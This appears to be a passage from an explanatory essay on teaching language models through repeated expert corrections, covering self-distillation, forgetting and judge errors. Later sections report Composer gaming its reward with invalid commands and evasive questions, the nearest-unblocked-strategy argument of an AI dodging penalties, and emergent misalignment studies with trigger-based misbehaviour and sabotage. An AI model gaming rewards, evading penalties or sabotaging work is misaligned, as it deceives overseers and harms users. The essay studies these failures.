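Self-distillation is on-policy because the student trains on text it wrote itself. Reinforcement learning is also on-policy, and several groups found in 2025 that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Idan Shenfeld and two co-authors, gives the best-known explanation, which is that a new task usually has many solutions and on-policy training tends to find one close to what the model already does. The paper found that divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot.

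Reinforcement learning needs a reward, though, and an expert's comment isn't a number. SDFT gets around this. Shenfeld and colleagues show that its training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

so an answer earns more the more the demonstration raises its probability. This follows from the assumption that the teacher behaves like the best possible model near the current one.

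To test forgetting, researchers trained one model on three skills in turn: choosing software tools, answering chemistry questions and clinical reasoning. With SDFT, the model learned each skill and kept the others. With supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell once it started on the next. The demonstrations came from existing datasets. This is direct evidence that corrections can accumulate in one set of weights, but the test had only three stages, and the comparison was with the method most prone to forgetting.

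Hübotter and colleagues compared their self-distillation algorithm, SDPO, with a stronger baseline, GRPO, which is a widely used form of reinforcement learning. SDPO gives the teacher whatever feedback the environment provides, such as an error message from a failed program. GRPO uses only a score for each attempt, which it compares with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. It then gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame, and if all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing.

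On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8 per cent accuracy and GRPO 41.2, and SDPO needed only a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. On science questions and tool use, where the teacher received one of the student's own successful attempts instead of an error message, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. GRPO did better in some cases, such as biology questions, where Qwen3-8B scored 59.9 per cent with GRPO and 56.8 with SDPO. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, presumably because larger models make better use of feedback in the context window. These results show that models can learn quickly from feedback through self-distillation, but they don't measure what the model forgot during training.

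### When self-distillation forgets more

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in that order, once with SDPO and once with GRPO. Both methods are on-policy, so any difference has to come from how they turn the model's answers into weight changes.

SDPO learned faster at first. Its mathematics score rose from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent, compared with 44.7 for GRPO, and its science score reached 65.7 per cent, compared with 56.4 for GRPO. But by the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 per cent, and its tool-use score was 9.9 per cent, compared with 48.9 for the original model. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

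That was the better of two versions of SDPO, and its teacher's weights never changed. In the other version, the teacher's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student's after every step, and the model's performance collapsed in the third stage and stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues think that a teacher that changes quickly picks up the student's errors and then teaches them back. In mathematics training, they updated the teacher only every ten steps while keeping the overall rate of change the same, and the average score on five benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 71.8 per cent. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps gave 72.9 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent when it never changed.

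Training on more tokens didn't always help either. Including the model's written reasoning improved its performance on tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, but worsened it on mathematics and science. Long reasoning contains many repeated checks, habits of phrasing and false starts, and self-distillation trains the model on these too.

The forgetting also had a pattern that matters for corrections. Tasks very similar to the training material mostly improved, and so did very different ones. The largest losses were on tasks in between. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, shows this well:

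| Trained on | GPQA after GRPO | GPQA after SDPO, fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| Science | 62.5% | 61.6% |
| Tool use | 62.3% | 60.7% |
| Programming | 62.6% | 60.3% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that such tasks are close enough to the training material for the update to affect them, but too different to benefit. The same could happen with American dates, since they look almost exactly like British ones but need the opposite answer.

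Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning. Both results can be right if self-distillation forgets less than supervised fine-tuning but more than reinforcement learning. But keeping three skills is still a very different outcome from collapsing in the third stage, and the experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most.

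### Whether the model learns from the correction itself

A student can improve without learning anything from the hint. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested this in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* with mathematics problems, using a worked solution as the hint. The Qwen3 models they used can answer directly or, in thinking mode, write out a long passage of reasoning first. The largest gains occurred when the teacher was in thinking mode and the student was not.

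They then took the solution away from the teacher. After 100 updates, the student scored higher than one whose teacher had the solution, by 15.2 points for models with 4 billion weights and 8.6 points for models with 8 billion. For the smallest model, the difference was only 1.4 points, which could be chance. Much of the apparent benefit of the solutions therefore came from the teacher's thinking mode. This control serves the same purpose as Cupiał and colleagues' retries without feedback.

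The teachers were also better at recovering from mistakes than at detecting them. When Qiu and Agarwal cut off attempts just after a mistake, the largest model went on to solve the problem 63 per cent of the time without the solution and 88.5 per cent with it. But when asked whether an attempt was correct so far, the teachers caught only between 13 and 26 per cent of the attempts that contained an error, even with the solution in view. A model can use a solution to reach the right answer without working out where the earlier attempt went wrong. Token probabilities, which are a different measure from answers to explicit questions, didn't reliably separate right attempts from wrong ones either.

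One remedy is to remove whatever the teacher gets from the hint alone. Purified OPSD, a method by Shen and colleagues that Qiu and Agarwal also tested, builds its target roughly as

$$\log p_{\text{target}}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, c) - \log p(y \mid c) + \text{constant}.$$

If a phrase is likely only because it appears in the solution, the last two terms cancel and the student isn't trained to copy it. After 100 updates with student and teacher both in thinking mode, ordinary self-distillation had lowered the three models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the purified version had raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. So the solutions did contain something useful that ordinary self-distillation failed to teach.

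### A pilot with verified corrections

The same paper contains a small experiment that comes closer to expert correction. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found a mistake in each of a set of failed attempts and wrote an instruction for repairing it. Given this instruction and the solution, the Qwen3 model then continued the attempt from the mistake. Qiu and Agarwal kept only continuations that reached the verified answer and made sense without the solution, and used the shortest one for each question. This gave 125 questions for the 4-billion-weight model and 102 for the 8-billion-weight model.

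They trained on most of these and held out 25 and 20 questions. Updates on corrections replaced a quarter, half or all of the 48 self-distillation updates. The correction updates used supervised fine-tuning, so the pilot doesn't test self-distillation on corrections. The table gives averages over three runs of the smaller model.

| Measure | Original model | No corrections | A quarter | Half | All |
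|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen corrections (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.441 | 0.404 | 0.384 | 0.361 |
| Recovers after a mistake | 91.5% | 93.8% | 92.0% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| Solves the question from the start | 88.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 87.2% |
| Five mathematics competitions | 60.4% | 60.2% | 58.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |

Training on more corrections made the model better at predicting new ones, but not at recovering from mistakes. The result was similar for the larger model, whose recovery rate was 88.5 per cent without corrections and 86.9 per cent when all the updates used them. A falling loss on held-out corrections can therefore be a misleading sign of progress, because the loss measures how well the model continues a correction that someone else has begun.

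The pilot is too small to show much about recovery. The models scored between 86 and 92 per cent before training, which left little room to improve, and each held-out question is worth 4 or 5 points. The gap between 93.8 and 87.7 per cent is one and a half questions. Inputs on which the model usually fails, such as British dates, would be a much better test.

The loss of 7 points on the mathematics competitions is firmer evidence, and two controls help to explain it. When the smaller model trained for just as long on its own correct answers to the same questions, it lost only 0.7 points. A stricter comparison used two sets of continuations that started from the same mistakes and were equal in length. One set was the corrections, which the model had written with help, and the other it had written without help. The model scored 53.2 per cent after training on the corrections and 59.5 per cent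 after training on the other set. The loss therefore came from something in the text of the corrections, rather than from repeated training on a small dataset.

Answer length may have played a part. The share of competition answers that reached the length limit fell from 2.6 to 0.2 per cent, so the model had probably learned to finish sooner. The researchers had chosen the shortest correction for each question, and difficult problems often need long reasoning. An expert who writes brief corrections could unintentionally teach a model the same habit.

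### When each result should hold

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of why hints can protect old abilities. It treats reasoning as a walk through a network of statements. Most steps only restate something in an equivalent form, which the model can already do. A few steps require a real idea, and the model rarely takes them. Learning a task means making those few steps more likely.

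Supervised fine-tuning trains on every step of a correct path. In this theory, the hint used in self-distillation specifies only the difficult steps, so the student and the teacher have the same probabilities at the other steps and the gradient there is zero. If three steps in a thirty-step path are difficult, self-distillation changes the model at three steps at most, while supervised fine-tuning changes it at all thirty. Another task may need a different choice at one of the other twenty-seven steps, and supervised fine-tuning can overwrite that choice. The two methods learn a single task about equally well but differ in how they affect tasks learned earlier.

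The proof needs several conditions:

- The hint names the right steps, and the teacher uses it perfectly.
- The original model already handles the easy steps and takes each difficult one at least occasionally.
- If two related tasks share a difficult step, both need the same choice there.

These conditions partly explain the experiments. SDFT comes close to meeting them when the task is choosing a software tool, because the answer is short and the demonstration makes the teacher right every time. In long mathematical reasoning, the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's at many points unrelated to the mistake, so the update is no longer confined to a few steps. A teacher that keeps changing makes this worse. Qiu and Agarwal's teachers reached right answers without reliably recognising errors, so their hints did not point to the right steps either. But nobody has varied these conditions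 one at a time in a large language model, so this explanation remains a plausible reading of separate experiments.

The hospital's dates violate the last condition, because British and American records need opposite choices at the step where the model decides which number is the day. The proof therefore gives no guarantee for the American records, however precise the hint is. Uemura and Suzuki themselves call this condition a strong assumption.

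On-policy training can only correct the student in situations it gets into. If the student always takes the same route, it may learn the task from the usual starting point and still fail when it has to start halfway through. An agent has the same problem if an expert corrects only its usual runs.

### Separating requirements from preferences

Even a good training method can apply a correction too widely, a problem Moritz Stephan and colleagues called overgeneralisation in 2024. Their method, C3PO, takes a piece of feedback, such as a rule about style, and has a language model invent prompts where the feedback applies and others where it doesn't. Training changes the answers to the first group and keeps the answers to the second close to the original model's. They reported 30 per cent less overgeneralisation than with putting the feedback in the prompt. For the hospital, invented American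 records would belong in the second group.

SLIFT, the method by Li and colleagues, classifies each part of a feedback message separately as a Fix, which every valid answer has to satisfy, a Spec, which only some answers need, or a Null, which is unusable. In simulated feedback on Qwen3-8B's answers, 24 per cent of the parts were Fixes, 51 per cent were Specs and 26 per cent were Nulls. A method that trained on whole messages would therefore mix general requirements with about twice as many local preferences.

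SLIFT trains a separate LoRA adapter for each of the two useful kinds. One adapter, the Generalist, learns the Fixes by self-distillation. The researchers had stored conversations to work with, so it trains on the answers in those logs instead of producing new ones, which makes this an off-policy version. At each token it minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^G \,\|\, p^H) + 0.5\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^G \,\|\, p^B),$$

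where $p^G$ gives the Generalist's probabilities, $p^H$ the original model's with the Fixes in view, and $p^B$ the original model's without them. The second term keeps the Generalist close to its old behaviour, at some cost to the correction. In the date example, where the original model gives "3" a probability of 95 per cent with the correction and 10 per cent without it, the best compromise is about 77 per cent.

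The other adapter, the Specialist, handles the Specs. It receives the task and the Generalist's answer, but no feedback, and either keeps the answer or writes a short note on what to change. The Generalist then revises the answer once. For example, if users often ask for a summary at the top of long reports, the Specialist should learn to request one when a long report lacks it and to leave short replies unchanged.

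The table shows average scores on unseen tasks from MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| A-Mem, the best of four memory systems | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on revised answers | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| SDPO on the whole message | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

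Most methods that used the feedback did no better than ignoring it. The memory systems did worse, though each had only five stored items per task. SLIFT gained only 3 to 7 points, but it came first in all four groups of tasks for both models. The test tasks come from the same datasets as the training tasks, so the gain is on new cases of familiar kinds of task.

Li and colleagues also removed one part of SLIFT at a time, with these results for Ministral3-14B. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The models in the IFEval column had trained on feedback from real users.

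| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7% |
| Each message treated as a single unit | 51.3 | 67.9% |
| Parts sorted without looking at the task | 50.7 | 67.3% |
| Fixes and Specs both in the Generalist | 51.1 | 67.6% |
| Specs discarded | 51.4 | 67.3% |
| Specialist never trained to leave an answer alone | 50.9 | 57.6% |

The original model scores about 66 per cent on IFEval. A Specialist trained only on cases that needed a change scored 8 points lower. Experts who comment only on faulty answers produce this kind of dataset. Putting the Specs in the Generalist's default behaviour worked about as well as discarding them, which suggests that the useful part of learning a preference is learning when it applies.

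Real users' feedback was much harder to use. A separate model judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, and clear about the problem and how to fix it. The feedback met all these criteria in 97 per cent of the simulated cases but only 50 per cent of the real ones. After training on real feedback, Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on IFEval, and a scoring model rated its answers above the logged ones about 1 percentage point more often. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed.

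These users were not experts, and a specialist who corrects contracts or hospital records for a living would probably give clearer feedback. Still, the gap is a reason to expect less from any method whose results depend on simulated corrections. Li and colleagues also didn't test inputs just outside a Fix's scope, where a misapplied Fix would probably do the most damage.

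## What happens over long series of updates

Most of the results so far come from one round of training or a few stages. A hospital that retrains its model every night can't assume that the hundredth round will go like the first, because each round starts from the model that the earlier rounds produced. The model's own mistakes also affect what it learns next. If it gets worse, it fails more often, and whoever selects the attempts it learns from misses more of the failures.

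Suppose a model succeeds on a share $s$ of its tasks, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of the successes and 5 per cent of the failures as lessons. The share of failures among the lessons is then

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-s)}{0.9\,s + 0.05\,(1-s)}.$$

If the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time, 4 per cent of the answers the judge accepts are wrong. That share rises to 18 per cent if the model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and to 51 per cent if it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, even though the judge's error rates stay the same. A small decline in the model therefore makes its next training data worse, which can cause a larger decline.

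*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) isolated a similar loop with no expert or judge. A language model wrote 105 passages and trained briefly on each one before writing the next. At first it predicted human-written text about as well as a copy that wrote without training, but by the end it was much worse. When a frozen copy wrote the passages instead, so that the updates couldn't affect later training text, over 98 per cent of the additional damage disappeared at two model sizes.

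Mixing in human writing at regular intervals also helped. Replacing 21 of the 105 passages this way left about 7 per cent of the damage. Replacing 33 in bursts left about 60 per cent, because the model still trained on its own writing for long stretches. Expert corrections may likewise help more if they arrive steadily rather than in one large batch every few months, though nobody has tested this with experts.

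### A year of nightly training

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small language models through up to a year of updates. The Qwen3 models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, small enough for a phone or laptop. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a judge picked the attempts it should learn from. Overnight, the model trained a LoRA adapter on the new lessons and replayed recent ones. Kongsilp did 127 runs, all with simulated users.

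Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. Each regular exam used the same 50 held-out requests, scored from 0 to 100. The table shows averages after two weeks, usually over five runs.

| Who picked the lessons | What the choice depended on | Exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| An "oracle" | The true result | 63 |
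| A fixed rule | The simulated user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| A separate model, the reader | The request and the user's reaction | 23 to 45, depending on the version |
| Nobody (no training) | – | 14 |

With the oracle, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged themselves reached 55 without the user's words and 45 with them by day 7, but a week later they had lost about half of that. Someone who evaluated the models for only one week would have recommended self-judging.

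The decline persisted when Kongsilp let five models that judged themselves with the user's feedback continue for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. The one model that trained on the oracle's choices for a year finished at 61. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't prevent the decline. The average scores of four such designs fell from between 46 and 53 on day 7 to between 26 and 38 on day 14.

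These scores measure a fairly simple skill. Before training, the model bought something on only 19 per cent of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After training with the oracle, it bought something on 99 per cent, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. It had mainly learned to finish the purchase. The models that collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything, so a few lessons could teach this skill or, if they were bad, undo it. A more complicated skill might take longer to learn and to lose.

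### When polite users mislead the judge

The reader in the table is a separate model whose weights stay fixed during a run, so the learning model can't influence it. In the first test, the simulated users reacted plainly to each result. By day 14, four of the five runs had reached between 34 and 59, and the other was at 6.

Kongsilp then had Gemini 3 Flash play users who were vague or polite, or who moved on. Three of the five runs with a second version of the reader collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night, while the other two reached 55 and 57. In each collapsed run, the reader had scored one to three polite farewells as successes. One shopper had asked for loafers in size 6.5, and the model had bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt its top score.

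A third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores the attempt only if it is. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0 per cent of farewells and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the second version. The comparison is biased towards the third version, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the failure and put an almost identical example in its labelling guide. The third version also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59 per cent compared with 70 per cent for the second.

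Four of the five runs with the stricter reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth fell to zero after learning from one farewell on the first night. The other four declined to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the level of self-judging.

Their lessons stayed clean, with only 2 to 10 per cent failures, but there were only about two a day, compared with twenty for the oracle. This scarcity may have caused the decline, although some earlier runs kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons. Testing an oracle limited to two lessons a day would help settle this, and Kongsilp lists that as future work.

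Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, runs with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.81. It was −0.61 without the oracle's runs, and the relationship was weak among the self-judging runs alone. Kongsilp calls the correlation partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures.

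The first night gives better evidence, because all the runs start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher, and the exception never learned anything. A run had at most six lessons that night, so one failure could make up most of its training. A hospital could reduce this risk by having an expert check the first few batches of corrections especially carefully.

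### When the user cannot check the result

Kongsilp designed the shoppers to react to the true result. In a second benchmark, τ²-bench, the model handles customer service for airlines and shops, and the simulated customer can't see whether the company's database has changed. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights and thanked it even though it had failed to do so. The reader understood the thanks correctly, but the customer was mistaken. Only 20 per cent of the conversations that the reader accepted had succeeded.

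After 30 days, the three larger models that learned from these reactions solved an average of 4 per cent of exam tasks, down from 23 per cent. The models that learned from the oracle also fell, to 13 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the oracle's lessons came from airline tasks, which the models were already better at. Their airline score rose from 28 to 35 per cent, but their score on telephone support, which they never practised, fell from 32 to 10 per cent. So even accurate lessons can do harm if they cover the work unevenly. Each condition had only three runs and the exams were small, so changes of less than about ten points may be due to chance.

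For the hospital, it matters whether the expert has seen the original record. A clerk who approves "3 April" because it sounds plausible is in the same position as the airline customer.

Kongsilp's results may not apply to larger models, which may judge themselves better, or to real users, who may be more or less polite. All the runs also used one basic training recipe. In the shop, models trained with any judge but the oracle retried rejected attempts with a hint, and successful retries became extra training material. These retries may explain part of the gap between the oracle and the other judges. The study supports a general warning about long series of updates more strongly than any exact figure for how long a model will last.

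### How an early error survives

A long series can also settle on a wrong answer without any visible decline. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, explain this with a constant error $b$ in the training signal. Each step then moves the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla L(\theta_t) + b\big),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the true loss. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a small enough step, training settles where $\nabla L = -b$, although the right answer is where $\nabla L = 0$.

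Suppose a model has one weight, whose right value is 3. The true gradient is $\theta - 3$, and the training signal adds a constant error of 1 to it. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, the weight moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and after ten steps it is almost exactly 2. Training looks finished because the weight has almost stopped moving, but more steps with the same signal won't take it past 2. Large language models have far more complicated losses, so the proof shows only that this can happen.

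Zhang and colleagues simulated a search for the best material. A program chose where to run each experiment based on its results so far. Region A was broad and fairly good, while region B was small, remote and slightly better. After 332 noisy measurements, the program still ranked A above B in 19 of 20 runs. The researchers excluded the other run because the search had found a third good region. They then added a few exact measurements and refitted the program's model.

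| Extra measurements | Taken at random | Taken near B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 runs corrected | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

Five well-placed measurements outweighed the 332 earlier ones. Ten random measurements changed nothing, presumably because they almost never fell near such a small region. A single measurement at the exact centre of B also corrected all 19 runs. In a matched test where A really was better, none of the extra measurements reversed the correct ranking.

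The correction changed the ranking of A and B but didn't improve predictions elsewhere as much. One run switched to B after one measurement, back to A after two, and to B again after five, so a single successful test after a correction is weak evidence that the correction will last.

The researchers knew that the ranking was wrong and knew where to look. Similarly, the hospital would have to know to test American records.

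Zhang and colleagues found something similar with images. After they trained a model on pictures of cars with a small mark in the corner, adding the mark to other pictures changed 33.5 per cent of its answers. They then trained it further on 50 pictures, about half of them cars without the mark and half other objects with the mark and their correct labels. This lowered the share to about 10 per cent, while the same pictures without any marks lowered it only to about 25 per cent. In both cases the training also replayed old pictures. Even after training on the marked pictures, the model depended on the mark more than a model that had never learned the false connection, for which the share was about 1 per cent.

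### Corrections that are wrong, disputed or out of date

A model applies an expert's consistent mistake to new cases just as it applies a correct lesson. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using a program that multiplied the final answer by 1.25 whenever a question involved percentages, ratios or fractions. On unseen questions of this kind, accuracy fell from 67 to 11 per cent after 1,000 training steps and to 6 per cent after 8,000. On other questions, it fell only from 77 to 70 per cent. Meanwhile, the training loss dropped from 0.237 to 0.007, because it measured agreement with the wrong answers.

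Scattered mistakes can do much less harm. In another experiment, a program gave half of the car pictures a random wrong label, and accuracy on cars still ended between 92 and 94 per cent. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine other categories, each wrong label appears on fewer than 6 per cent of the car pictures, so "car" is still by far the most common label.

The result was very different when the wrong labels depended on the model's own answers. If the model was right, the program changed the label to the category the model had ranked second. If the model was wrong, the program used its wrong answer as the label. With the same 50 per cent chance of interference, average final accuracy was between 23 and 50 per cent, though individual runs varied widely. An expert who approves plausible answers without checking them would be closer to this case than to random labelling.

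Experts may also disagree with each other. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) note that even highly experienced clinicians often label the same case differently because of bias, differences in judgement and slips. They used intensive-care data to study how such inconsistency affects trained models, and noted that few others had examined the question in real settings.

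Disagreement between experts limits how closely a trained model can match their corrections. Suppose two experts each correct half of the records and would disagree about 10 per cent of them. A fixed rule can match at most one expert on each disputed record, so on average it can agree with no more than 95 per cent of the corrections. The hospital can estimate this limit by giving both experts the same sample of records. If the model already agrees with 95 per cent of their corrections, further training on the same mixture of corrections can't raise that figure.

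Disagreement can also keep a model from settling. In the one-weight example, if two experts take turns and their errors are +1 and −1, the weight ends up alternating between about 2.67 and 3.33. Its average is right, but its value at any time depends on who made the last correction. PatchRAG involves no training, but its score also fell by about six points when its store held a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

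Some apparent disagreement is only a difference in preferences. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, shouldn't make every later recipe vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to sort critical feedback from real conversations. The model classified only 48 per cent of it as containing advice that should apply to every user with the same question. A person who reviewed a sample agreed with 86 per cent of the model's classifications.

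If the hospital used a second model to check corrections before training, that model could discard the ones that teach something the trained model couldn't have worked out by itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers with and without feedback, and selected the cases where only the revision with feedback solved the problem. When a strong model compared the two revisions, it often failed to prefer the one that worked. For real conversations, it chose correctly in 34 per cent of cases when a large model had written the revisions and in 54 per cent when a small one had.

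Those two figures are uncertain because another model decided which revisions had solved the problem, and its decisions on real conversations agreed poorly with a human reviewer's. For errors the researchers planted, where agreement was good, the judge chose correctly in 55 and 81 per cent of cases.

Standards can also change after an expert makes a correction. The review *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* notes that the definition of sepsis has evolved, and that changes in coding practice can give patients with the same disease different diagnostic codes. A correction that was right when it was made may later teach the model an outdated definition.

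Replay makes this worse if the stored corrections have no dates. Suppose the hospital has 500 corrections under an old standard and collects 20 a week under a new one. If it retrains on all of them equally, the old corrections will outnumber the new ones for 25 weeks. If it keeps only the latest 150, the new ones will outnumber the old during the fourth week, but the hospital will also lose older corrections that are still valid. If it records which standard each correction follows, it can remove only the outdated ones.

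### Repeated updates in products

Companies have trained AI models on regular feedback for several years. In 2022, Anthropic reported updating its assistant about once a week with new comparisons of paired answers from crowdworkers. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, now updates its models much more often, using its customers' reactions.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

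$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25 per cent. Cursor needed between 1.5 and 2 hours to release each new version and collect reactions to it. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Part of that gain may come from staying silent in difficult cases, which is useful to a programmer but doesn't mean that the model has learned to solve them.

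By March 2026, Cursor was applying the method to Composer, its coding agent, and could release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions, and that the new version must pass a set of tests before release. In a comparison run on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show whether the model retains what it learned in one cycle after a hundred more.

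Composer also learned to increase its reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. It noticed the second when monitoring showed that the model was editing code less often, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

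GitHub had a related problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. In *The road to better completions*, the company explains that rewarding acceptance too heavily could favour many short, simple suggestions. It therefore also began to measure how much of the accepted text programmers kept. This feedback takes longer to collect, but it gives less credit to suggestions that programmers soon delete. A faulty edit that nobody notices would still count in the model's favour.

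## Correcting unsafe behaviour

Cursor had to close two separate loopholes in Composer's reward. According to an argument associated with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, people should expect to need separate fixes like these whenever they correct harmful behaviour one action at a time.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The original text is Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia that covered AI alignment. It describes an optimiser, a system that scores the available actions and takes the highest-scoring one. If that action, $X$, is harmful, programmers can subtract a penalty $P$ from the score of everything they recognise as $X$. The optimiser then takes whichever action now scores highest, which may be a close variant of $X$ that the penalty doesn't cover.

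Suppose a hospital's telephone assistant earns reward for satisfying callers. Revealing a patient's diagnosis earns 10, naming the patient's ward earns 9 and offering to pass on a message earns 4. After the hospital adds a penalty of 100 for revealing a diagnosis, the assistant names the ward instead, and a caller who hears "oncology" can still infer that the patient probably has cancer.

Arbital's example is an AI that maximises human happiness. The programmers penalise it for giving people heroin, so it plans to use cocaine, then a newly invented drug, and later an advertising campaign that persuades people to take heroin themselves. After each new penalty, the AI behaves well until it is capable enough to find another option. Eventually it is too capable for the programmers to edit, and it finds a way to alter human brains directly. Good behaviour after a correction may therefore mean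 only that the AI hasn't found the next option yet.

The argument has three premises:

- The AI searches for actions that serve a goal, so an action similar to the forbidden one will probably serve it too.
- There are too many possible actions for the programmers to describe all the similar ones. In noughts and crosses they could check every square.
- The AI has no exact definition of what people value. A chess program does have an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching its idea of a good position.

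Arbital applies the argument to labelled examples as well as penalties. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated, and a few examples won't define it. The article therefore recommends letting an AI choose only from approved kinds of action, rather than from everything not forbidden.

In the article's comments, a critic addressed as Paul agrees that "maximise this, except in these ways" is a hopeless design for advanced AI, but doubts that sensible people would use it. The author thinks the two disagree about whether advanced AIs will maximise anything over a rich set of options.

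The premises fit some language models better than others. A model that has only learned to continue text isn't searching for ways to satisfy callers, but reinforcement learning can make it behave more like an optimiser, as it did with Composer. The third premise may also fit language models less well, because their training text contains a lot about what people consider harmful, so a few corrections might be enough to connect a model's behaviour to a concept it already has.

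### When narrow training spreads

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known evidence that narrow training can have such broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then misbehaved even in conversations unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

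How far the misbehaviour spread depended on the apparent purpose of the flawed code. When the user in the training examples requested the code for a security class, the model didn't become hostile. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

Later studies found similar effects in other settings. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues caused broad misbehaviour by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI reported that training on a few hundred good examples could reverse the effect. At Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became more willing to sabotage work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting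 largely prevented it from learning other misbehaviour. These experiments used prepared datasets and automatic rewards, with no experts correcting the models.

According to the nearest-unblocked argument, a safety correction may affect too few cases, because an optimiser can keep its goal while programmers remove its options one by one. This is compatible with emergent misalignment, which shows that fine-tuning can change a model's general tendencies and so affect cases far outside the intended class.

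After learning from twenty corrected calls in which it refuses to reveal a diagnosis, the hospital's assistant might still name the ward, might learn to protect private information in general, or might start refusing to give patients their own results. The tests should therefore include requests for ward names, calls from patients and unrelated questions. The evidence that good behaviour spreads as easily as bad is weaker, because the few hundred good examples mostly restored what earlier training had taught the model.

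### Ten failures and their side effects

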